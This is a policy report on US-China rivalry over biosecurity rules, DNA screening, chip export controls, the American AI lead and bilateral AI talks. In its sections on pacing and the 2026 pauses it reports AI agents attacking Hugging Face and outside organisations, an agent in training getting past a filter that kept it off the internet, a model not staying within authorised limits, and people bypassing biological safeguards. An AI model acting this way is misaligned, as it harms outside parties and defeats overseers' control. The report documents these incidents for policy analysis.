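China first issued national rules for pathogen laboratories in November 2004, months after the SARS infections at the Beijing virology institute. Its Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, is broader. Mondaq's *我国生物安全及人类遗传资源监管合规要点综述（2026版）* (2026), a legal guide for drug companies, explains that the law divides biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk. Only organisations legally established in China may do high-risk or medium-risk work. They must get official approval or file the project with the authorities, and prepare a risk assessment and an emergency plan. Buyers must register listed equipment and biological agents so that officials can trace them.

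The law also makes the head of a pathogen laboratory responsible for its safety, along with the legal representative of the organisation that set it up. Since January 2025 the National Health Commission has reviewed plans to build high-containment laboratories.

On paper, China's law covers more than the American policy, because it applies to private research as well as government-funded work. The Congressional Research Service points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) that the United States has no single law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties, apart from a programme for certain listed agents and toxins. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well China enforces its rules. In 2019 a state-owned vaccine factory in Lanzhou released bacteria that infected thousands of people. Officials revoked the factory's vaccine licences and later compensated residents,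 but took months to disclose how far the infection had spread.

China's Biosecurity Law serves both safety and competition. Rivalry with the United States probably didn't prompt it, since legislators were already considering a draft in October 2019, a year after the birth of the gene-edited babies, and the pandemic then made it urgent. But the law also declares China's sovereignty over its genetic and biological resources, a way of keeping them from foreigners.

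### What the dispute over COVID-19 changed

Scientists still disagree about whether the virus that causes COVID-19 came from an animal or a laboratory. Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* ties the 2025 order on gain-of-function research to Trump's belief in a leak. In January 2025, the CIA judged, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely than a natural one. A World Health Organization (WHO) expert group concluded in June 2025 that most of the available evidence pointed to an animal origin. The group could not rule out a leak because China had not supplied information it had requested, including records of safety conditions at Wuhan laboratories.

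Inspection was the first control that the rivalry weakened. In July 2021 the WHO proposed audits of laboratories in Wuhan, and a senior Chinese health official rejected the plan, calling it arrogant towards science. Chinese officials have since argued that investigators should look at the United States instead, and the government repeated this argument in a white paper in April 2025. A government that expects investigators to blame it has a reason to keep them out whether or not it has anything to hide, so China's refusal is weak evidence of a laboratory leak.

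American funding gave the US a limited alternative to inspection. The National Institutes of Health paid for bat virus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through an American non-profit, and could ask for records of the work. When the institute failed to hand over its laboratory notebooks, US officials stopped its funding and in 2023 barred it from receiving federal money for ten years. Asking for records achieved little when a laboratory would not cooperate, but a funder that has withdrawn completely can't ask at all. The 2026 policy requires such a withdrawal from every laboratory in a country of concern.

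Sample sharing had begun to break down before the pandemic. *The New York Times* reported in August 2018 that China had withheld samples of a dangerous bird flu virus from the United States for more than a year. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, which weakened the country's place in the main international system for exchanging flu samples. Trump had complained about the WHO's handling of COVID-19 and China's much smaller contributions to its budget.

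New Chinese rules could make some exchanges harder still. In November 2026 the National Health Commission revised its rules on human tissues, cells and genetic data, according to Global Times' *China issues revised rules on human genetic resources management to strengthen biosecurity*. Foreigners may not collect such material in China, and a Chinese institution needs the commission's approval to send it abroad. The rules don't cover pathogens as such, but they could restrict the sharing of blood samples from infected patients, because those samples also contain human cells. Chinese officials had practical grounds for tighter control. In 2025 customs officers broke up a ring that had smuggled more than 100,000 blood samples from pregnant women out of the country.

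### Who has to screen DNA orders?

A company can use nucleic acid synthesis screening to check, before it ships synthetic DNA or RNA, whether the sequence is linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Jason Gammack, who works for a DNA manufacturer, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning a customer away. A competitor that skips screening may win the order, so companies would be tempted to skip it even if there were no rivalry between countries.

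On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new DNA screening policy, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nuclear and biological threat non-profit NTI, describes the policy as an improvement because government testers will check the screening tools, whereas the 2024 version relied on companies' assurances. The new policy will take full effect in October 2027, but only for customers with federal life sciences funding.

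The best evidence on China comes from *Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology* (Zhang, 2025). Zhang directs a biosafety centre at Tianjin University that surveyed the industry, and his findings predate the new American policy.

| | United States, late 2026 | China, 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who must screen | Suppliers to recipients of federal life sciences money | Apparently no general requirement |
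| Private customers | Not covered | Depends on the company |
| Shortest sequence screened | 50 nucleotides (DNA or RNA units) | 50 at some companies, 200 at others |
| Orders from abroad | A certified supplier screens all orders | Stricter checks than for domestic orders |
| Main weakness | Suppliers to private customers can opt out | Some databases updated only once a year; heavy reliance on who the customer is |

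Chinese companies are reluctant to accept a mandate because their profit margins are very low. Chinese scientists are nevertheless studying the American approach. In *基因合成筛查的机制及应用* (2025), Wang, Sun and Zhang argue that lists of dangerous organisms can't keep up with new synthetic genes. They present screening as a way to supplement such lists and perhaps eventually replace them.

A gap in one country's controls weakens the other's, because a customer refused by one supplier can look for a less careful one elsewhere. Even perfect American screening would not stop somebody in China from ordering synthetic DNA from a local company, and a resulting outbreak could reach the United States. Gaps in American screening endanger China in the same way. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) cites expert estimates that 20 per cent of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened.

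Washington could spread its screening standards through trade. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to American customers, even without a treaty. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* favours a rule for everyone who sells to Americans, partly because it would also bind Chinese companies. But trade pressure would have the least effect on the orders that worry Zhang, those from Chinese customers to Chinese suppliers. It also depends on Chinese companies hoping to sell to Americans, so they will have less reason to meet American screening standards if Congress shuts them out through measures like the BIOSECURE Act.

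In this case politicians have used the rivalry to argue for a safety constraint. Tom Cotton, a Republican senator known for his hostility to Beijing, introduced a bill in January 2026 that would require all DNA suppliers to screen their orders. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) quotes his office as saying it would "ensure American leadership in biosecurity". The large American suppliers want such a law because they already pay for screening and it would make their competitors pay too. Neither Cotton's bill nor a similar one in the House had become law by early December 2026.

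### AI tools for biology

Chatbots could help people with little training to work with pathogens, while specialised design tools could help experts create new genetic sequences. Someone would still have to make and test the result, so DNA screening is also an important check on AI. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that current screening tools might miss some AI-designed sequences.

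No US federal law requires developers to test an AI model for biological risk before releasing it. The July 2026 policy covers AI-designed organisms once someone applies for federal funding to create them, but it does not cover purely computational work unless a country or institution of concern is involved. A White House group will monitor the field, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

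American developers therefore rely largely on their own frameworks. OpenAI's covers biological risks, and the company has offered up to $50,000 to anyone who finds a general way around ChatGPT's biological safeguards. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that working scientists had bypassed its biological safeguards and its limits on access from certain regions. Anthropic didn't claim that the scientists meant harm, but people who did might have managed the same.

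China's compulsory tests for public chatbots don't specifically cover biological weapons, and its guidance that does is voluntary.

Open-weight release weakens any national rule, because people can download a model, remove its safeguards and use it without being monitored. A strict American rule would do little about a Chinese open-weight model of similar ability, and Chinese regulators have the same problem with American ones. An agreement between the two countries to test models before publishing their weights would help more than if one country tightened its rules for models that companies run on their own servers, though either side might suspect the other of using the tests to study its best models.

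The value of such rules depends greatly on how much AI helps a novice. Christine Wormuth, who heads NTI, points out in a statement on DNA screening that AI now outperforms many PhD virologists on questions about laboratory skills. But answering questions is easier than teaching someone to do the work.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Participants attempted safe laboratory tasks that together required skills similar to those needed to produce a virus. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did better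 on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were also consistent with anything from a modest reduction in success to an increase of more than 2.5 times.

Only about nine people finished the sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It also provides little evidence about models from late 2026, trained scientists, or people with months to practise. It does show that a model's high score on a biology test is poor evidence that a beginner can use its advice in a laboratory.

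### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its members, including the United States and China, from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. Unlike the treaty on chemical weapons, it has no inspectors. Members spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that visits would miss determined cheats while exposing companies' secrets and defensive research. This was well before the present rivalry with China, so the rivalry can't explain the lack of inspections.

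Dirk van der Kley gives another reason for weak controls in *Voluntary Weapons Control* (2026). Biological weapons have been ineffective on the battlefield, so governments have shown limited interest in regulating new technologies that could help make them. This would discourage strict rules even among friendly countries.

Recent editions of the State Department's yearly report on arms control compliance say that Chinese military medical institutions have done research with possible weapons uses, and that the United States lacks the information to determine whether China eliminated its suspected past biological weapons programme. The same reports make a stronger accusation against Russia and North Korea, saying that both have offensive programmes. China has told other members of the Biological Weapons Convention that it has never had an offensive programme. It says it complies fully with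 the treaty, accuses the United States of blocking inspections, and demands explanations of American-supported laboratories abroad, including in Ukraine. Washington says those laboratories work on public health and disease surveillance.

Neither country can settle the dispute by publishing more about its research, because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon and each would suspect the other of leaving something out. Inspectors could compare a laboratory's records with its equipment and staff, though this would not remove all doubt. China says it wants negotiations on inspections to resume, although it refused laboratory audits in Wuhan. Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system, but he did not explain how the system would get information from a secret laboratory.

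Less ambitious cooperation has made more progress. In 2021, during one of the worst periods in US-China relations, Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and an international network of science academies completed the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, which grew out of an earlier proposal by China and Pakistan. Their ten principles for scientists' codes of conduct cover matters such as training, risk management and how to publish sensitive results. Institutions choose whether to adopt the guidelines, and there are no inspectors or penalties, which is probably why the two sides could agree.

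DNA screening could be a practical next subject for negotiation. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) argues that screening fits countries' duties under the treaty because it controls access to dangerous material without hampering peaceful research. It proposes that members explicitly recognise this and develop shared practices. Suppliers could adopt common standards without either government having to let foreign inspectors into its military laboratories.

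### Does fear block safeguards or pay for defences?

Suspicion between the two countries has blocked some safeguards they could have shared. China rejected the proposed laboratory audits, and the United States now refuses to fund research in countries of concern, even when it might make laboratories safer. The Tianjin guidelines show that some cooperation is still possible, but the remaining cooperation is mostly voluntary and reveals little about any particular laboratory.

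Fear can also lead governments to spend more on vaccines, protective equipment and systems that detect outbreaks early. The Pentagon's 2023 review of biological defence named China among the main threats. But the clearest surge in American spending followed a domestic attack, the 2001 anthrax letters, which the FBI concluded were sent by an American government scientist. Civilian spending on biological defence rose from roughly $600 million a year to several billion. In China, the pandemic led planners to say in May 2020 that every province should have at least one high-containment laboratory. Such laboratories can identify a new disease faster, but each is also another place where an accident can happen.

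Fear of China has not reliably led the US to maintain its defences against biological threats either. In August 2025 the US health department began to wind down 22 mRNA vaccine development projects worth nearly $500 million, even though researchers can design such vaccines quickly during an outbreak. Officials questioned the vaccines' safety and effectiveness, but most specialists rejected those doubts.

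The evidence that suspicion blocks shared safeguards is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leads governments to fund better defences. Greater spending could also deepen suspicion. Soviet officials expanded their secret weapons programme after the treaty came into force, and some of its scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were doing the same. Defensive research can look offensive from outside, particularly when it is secret. The 2026 American policy lets agencies request a faster review, within 30 days, for research "critical to national security". A government may need that speed in an emergency, but Chinese officials have no way to check what the research is for.

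## Does a lead over China buy time for AI safety?

Some people who want slower AI development also want the United States to stay well ahead of China, because a country with a comfortable lead can slow down without losing first place. The best Chinese models are about six or seven months behind the best American ones. That lead would allow longer safety tests, but it would not provide the extra year or two that Anthropic's Dario Amodei hopes to gain unless China also slows down or falls further behind.

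### The argument for using a lead

The argument has three steps:

1. Limits on chip sales keep Chinese developers behind.
2. The lead lets American developers slow down without China overtaking them.
3. They use the extra time to make AI safer.

The best-known version of the argument is in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote it in September because AI had started to speed up its own development, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He considered today's models worth studying, and argued that an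 extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, companies in democracies to agree on limits to how fast they develop AI, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states. He accepts that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he therefore asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres.

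In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies had made a more modest request in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which said the world lacked the tools to deliberately control the speed of AI development (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter does not call for a pause.

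President Trump, who called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy, also said that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*). He and Amodei agree that China must not catch up (NDTV, *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*), but Amodei wants to use part of the American lead, while Trump wants to keep all of it. European governments gave Amodei little help, saying that halting AI was not an option (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*).

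### How chip controls work

The Commerce Department decides which chips need an export licence mainly by their total processing performance. This is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Since October 2023 a data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more has needed a licence for China. The rules also apply to chips made in Taiwan, because the factories there use American technology.

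| Date | Rule or decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment going to China | Nvidia sold China chips with slower connections |
| October 2023 | Tighter thresholds; licences for 43 countries | Nvidia designed the weaker H20 for China |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: licences worldwide, with exemptions for 18 allies | Officials never enforced it |
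| April 2025 | Ban on H20 sales to China | Trump allowed sales again in July |
| September 2025 | Restrictions on blacklisted companies extend to their subsidiaries | Officials suspended the rule in November |
| December 2025 | Trump agrees to H200 sales | Beijing avoided the chips |
| November 2026 | Licences for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | Beijing threatened countermeasures |

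Chipmakers can design chips that fall just below an export-control threshold. The 2022 rule covered only chips that exchanged data with one another quickly, so Nvidia made slower-connecting versions for China, and DeepSeek trained its models on some of them. In 2023 the Commerce Department replaced connection speed with "performance density", which compares a chip's processing performance with its size (Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023). Chinese organisations had also obtained chips through third countries, so the department required licences for exports to more countries (Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, 2023).

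The Trump administration has been inconsistent about which chips China may buy. It banned the H20 in April 2025, then agreed eight months later to allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance. Supporters of such sales argued they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips. Beijing avoided the H200 to protect its own chipmakers, and Nvidia has since stopped selling it under licence, as Eastland reported. In November 2026 Trump suggested China might be able to buy the newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*).

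China can also retaliate against US restrictions. A blacklisted company could once avoid them by buying through a subsidiary that was not itself blacklisted. In September 2025, the Commerce Department closed this loophole by extending the restrictions to any company at least half owned by blacklisted companies (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). China responded the next month with broad controls on rare earths, and both governments then suspended their measures. Washington's ability to hold China back therefore depends partly on how much American factories need China's rare earths.

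### Renting chips abroad

Before November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could legally rent time on one in another country, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The new rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates that to about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

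Sellers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If the data centre can't provide enough information, the seller must resolve the problem before going ahead. The rule can also apply to chips a data centre has already installed, if it later starts renting them to a Chinese company (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). Separately, exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although many American companies are exempt.

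The rule would slow down a project the size of DeepSeek's V3, the model on which the company built R1, without making it impossible. DeepSeek reported training V3 with 2,048 chips in about two months, and the same work would take about five months with 750 similar chips. Today's frontier models, however, need much more computing power. Chinese companies can still rent smaller amounts, which may be enough to run finished models for customers. Some may rent through intermediaries to hide their identity. The rule covers indirect access, but data centres in many countries would have to find out who their customers really are.

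### How far behind is China?

The main estimates of the gap in capability are close to one another:

| Source | Gap | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, a research organisation | About 7 months | Average delay before a Chinese model matches the American frontier, by public release date |
| 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit | 6.5 months | Age of the American models that score about as well on dozens of tests |
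| David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser | 6 to 9 months | His own judgement |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | About 9 months | Epoch's figure plus two months for models that American companies have not yet released |

The figures from 80,000 Hours and Sacks appear in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Epoch's figure is an average, and the gap has been as short as four months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

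Some accounts describe a much smaller gap, such as the 2 per cent that Abiri cites. That figure compares scores on a leaderboard on a single date, and developers may need months of work to gain the last 2 per cent. None of these figures shows which country uses AI more widely or makes better military use of it.

The gap in chip production is far wider. Huawei will produce about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, according to an analysis that Anthropic cited in a May 2026 policy paper (The Decoder). Huawei's output could grow even as that percentage falls, because Nvidia's output is growing too. Anthropic has lobbied for stricter chip controls and competes with Chinese developers, so it has two reasons to choose figures that make the controls look effective.

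Chinese developers use American chips as well as Huawei's, so they have more computing power than Huawei's output alone would provide. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts, counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP calculates from past progress that this advantage should put China about 13 months behind. It thinks copying American models recovers about half of that, which leaves a gap of about 6.5 months. This is close to the gap Epoch has measured, but as ChinaTalk says, there is little evidence on how much copying helps.

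### How much time would the lead buy?

Suppose American developers would reach a dangerous level of capability on a certain date, and Chinese developers would reach it seven months later. If the Americans take an extra year, the Chinese get there five months before them. The table shows how many months short the lead would be for different gaps, if China kept its present speed:

| Gap | One-year slowdown | Two-year slowdown |
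|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months short | 20 months short |
| 7 months | 5 months short | 17 months short |
| 9 months | 3 months short | 15 months short |
| 13 months (IFP's estimate without copying) | Long enough | 11 months short |

Slowing down instead of pausing wouldn't gain any more time. At half speed, American developers would use up a seven-month lead in 14 months, but they would make seven months' worth of progress in that time, so they would still gain only seven months.

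ChinaTalk argues that if American AI progress slowed, China's would slow too, because Chinese developers gain so much by following American ones. They train on the answers of American models, use methods that American researchers have already tested, and buy training data for much less a few months after it first goes on sale. A slowdown in the US would leave them fewer new models and methods to copy.

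How much this helps depends on the kind of slowdown. American companies could keep developing models at full speed but test each one for six more months before releasing it. Chinese companies would then also wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might not shrink. The delay would give American companies more time to find faults before the public used a model, but no more time before they had dangerous systems in their own data centres, which is what worries Amodei most.

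Limiting the computing power that companies can use for development would slow progress, but it would also shorten the American lead. If having 16 times as much computing power is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three months. American companies that gave up half their computing power would lose about three months of their lead. Giving up three-quarters would lose them six and a half months, roughly the whole lead, though Chinese developers would also have less to copy, which would reduce the loss. ChinaTalk expects a moderate limit to shorten the lead without eliminating it.

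Even on these favourable assumptions, the United States could slow down on its own for perhaps a year. A two-year slowdown would need Chinese cooperation or much more effective controls.

### Can controls keep China behind?

The oldest objection to export controls is that they push China to make its own chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the controls have disrupted the chip industry, provoked Chinese bans on critical minerals and failed to stop companies such as DeepSeek and Huawei from progressing. Huawei has bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, which led Washington to prepare a rival offer.

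However, China sought self-reliance before the controls, and Beijing avoided the H200 even after Trump had agreed to its sale, so lifting the controls now might not change China's course. China still depends on foreign chipmaking equipment, and the Dutch manufacturer ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The controls can therefore speed up China's chip industry in the long run and still leave its developers short of computing power for several years. That would be enough for Amodei's argument, since he expects the most dangerous period to come soon.

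Copying is a more immediate problem. A developer can put millions of questions to a stronger model and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Companies often do this legitimately with their own models, but Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies of doing it without permission. In February 2026 it disclosed about 16 million suspicious exchanges, mostly from MiniMax, and in September it attributed another 151 million to Alibaba. The Chinese government calls the American accusations groundless.

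American companies have begun to hide the reasoning that their models produce before answering, because it is especially useful for training copies. Anthropic says its measures have cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says its testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 per cent of attempts and now recover it in less than 1 per cent. These are the companies' own early figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find new methods. Resellers in China also provide access to Claude through foreign servers, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data.

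Hiding a model's reasoning helps least in programming, because customers can still see which files the model changes and which tests it runs, and a Chinese developer can train on those actions. Programming is also the skill most needed for AI to build its successors or attack other computers, so the American lead may be smallest in the areas where Amodei most wants time.

### Would China take more risks?

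In one of the formal race models, a state that is behind but still able to win is the most likely to gamble on technology it barely understands. If Chinese developers release AI models quickly, that would fit this prediction, but a company might do the same simply to win customers. The Cairo Review essay, like Rendall and colleagues, warns that a government might attack first if it thought its rival was about to win. The essay names data centres and Taiwan as possible targets.

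Export controls may also make it harder to persuade China to slow down. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told Bloomberg that if Washington wants cooperation on AI, Beijing would like it to remove the controls and take Chinese companies off its blacklists. Amodei wants to keep the controls while seeking an agreement, much as Washington and Moscow negotiated arms limits while still competing. But the controls he relies on give Beijing a reason to refuse, and the arithmetic shows that the slowdown he wants probably needs China to slow down too.

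### Would developers use the time for safety?

American officials may never think the lead is large enough. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody gave her a clear answer. Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible". Qian finds that when Chinese models do badly in tests, people point to another Chinese advantage, such as electricity. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but without enough advanced chips it can't use the extra power to build better models.

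A national lead also does not ease the race between American companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), American developers agree that they may need to slow down, but none can risk doing so alone. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wanted the law he proposed in November to go beyond risk assessments and audits by requiring embedded evaluators, setting speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and controlling the pace of frontier AI more generally. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators. In *ModelTalk* (Schneider, Lambert and Sun), Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argued that nobody can measure where the frontier is. If he is right,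 a speed limit would be hard to enforce. Lambert still preferred "pacing" to a pause.

Amodei admits that a leading company also makes the whole field move faster. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi thinks this undermines Anthropic's strategy, because racing towards superintelligence to set a good example encourages others to race too. The strategy could still reduce the danger if rivals copied Anthropic's safety measures and would have developed AI just as quickly without Anthropic.

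### What the 2026 pauses show

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during badly configured tests, halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It announced this on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

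OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in training got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet. The company said it would pause other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools, and resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

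These pauses delayed the companies' work and probably cost them money, which shows that developers will sometimes put safety first. But they followed failures in the companies' own systems, and a company whose agents attack outsiders also has to worry about lawsuits and investigations. The pauses are therefore weaker evidence that a company would slow down for a year because it felt safely ahead. The early pauses were also too short to solve the problem. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest training run, and the filter failed on 20 September.

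The government has also delayed American models. Its export-control order took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for several weeks, and officials' concerns forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune. Chinese developers were still about six months behind in December, so the United States evidently kept its lead despite these delays.

Most proposed safety rules would shorten the lead even less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that their effect on the race is too small to matter next to the American advantage in computing power. For example, the 30-day review in Trump's June order would shorten a seven-month lead by at most one month, and by less if developers kept working on their next model while officials examined the last one.

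## What have the two governments agreed about AI risks?

A two-year American slowdown would probably require China to slow down too, but the two governments have not agreed to any slowdown. In 2024 they stated that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they promised to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. American officials say the two presidents went further in Shenzhen that November, but China's official account doesn't confirm this.

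### From Bletchley to the nuclear statement

Britain invited China to the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a nonbinding declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". On the second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading companies on plans to test new models before release.

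Later that month President Biden and President Xi agreed to hold talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser at the time, calls this the first meeting of its kind. He says the talks produced no significant results, although the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work. At the meeting, the Americans also complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions.

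Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" in Lima in November 2024. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says the statement took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials are wary of American proposals for reducing risk, and agreeing would set China apart from Russia, which had opposed similar language in international bodies.

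The statement is narrow. It doesn't stop either military from using AI to detect missiles or recommend a response, so a leader with ten minutes to react to an AI system's false alarm would still be in "control". Neither side can inspect the other's command systems to see whether it complies. The statement also required little change from Washington, because human control was already American policy.

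### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) reports that he and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". They also created one body for trade and another for investment. The effect on AI was less definite. According to Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, the visit helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* gives the views of specialists, who were less sure how much the newly announced channels would achieve.

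By 21 July the two governments were planning an official AI dialogue, according to a Reuters report cited by Asia Times (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on the incident channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's September visit to Washington. Each government then published its own account of the results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American text, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) summarises the Chinese one.

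| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
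| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Says "artificial intelligence" |

The two texts contain the same commitments and differ mainly in what they call AI. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake. China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but that statement does not commit China to using it.

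The name could affect which incidents count. No existing system meets researchers' definition of superintelligence. If American officials use the word to mean AI in general, the two channels are identical. If they mean only the most advanced systems, a break-in by an ordinary model might not count as an "SI incident". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence again in November without giving a specific definition.

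The leaders also described the purpose of their talks differently. Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was, and that this was "China's position also", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’* reports that Xi said at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Xi also wanted them to draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, which sounds like a complaint about chip controls. His foreign minister, Wang Yi, said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties*.

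Bessent described a fuller agenda on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. China's public summary mentioned neither subject, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had announced a separate date for the November round, so the presidents' meeting may have been intended as that round.

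### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

China published its account on the day of the meeting, 19 November. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's own view, while the joint commitment it reports is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The article does not mention AI in military decisions.

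The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* gives a slightly stronger version, in which both sides pledged more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account. The United States had not yet published its own account when the article appeared.

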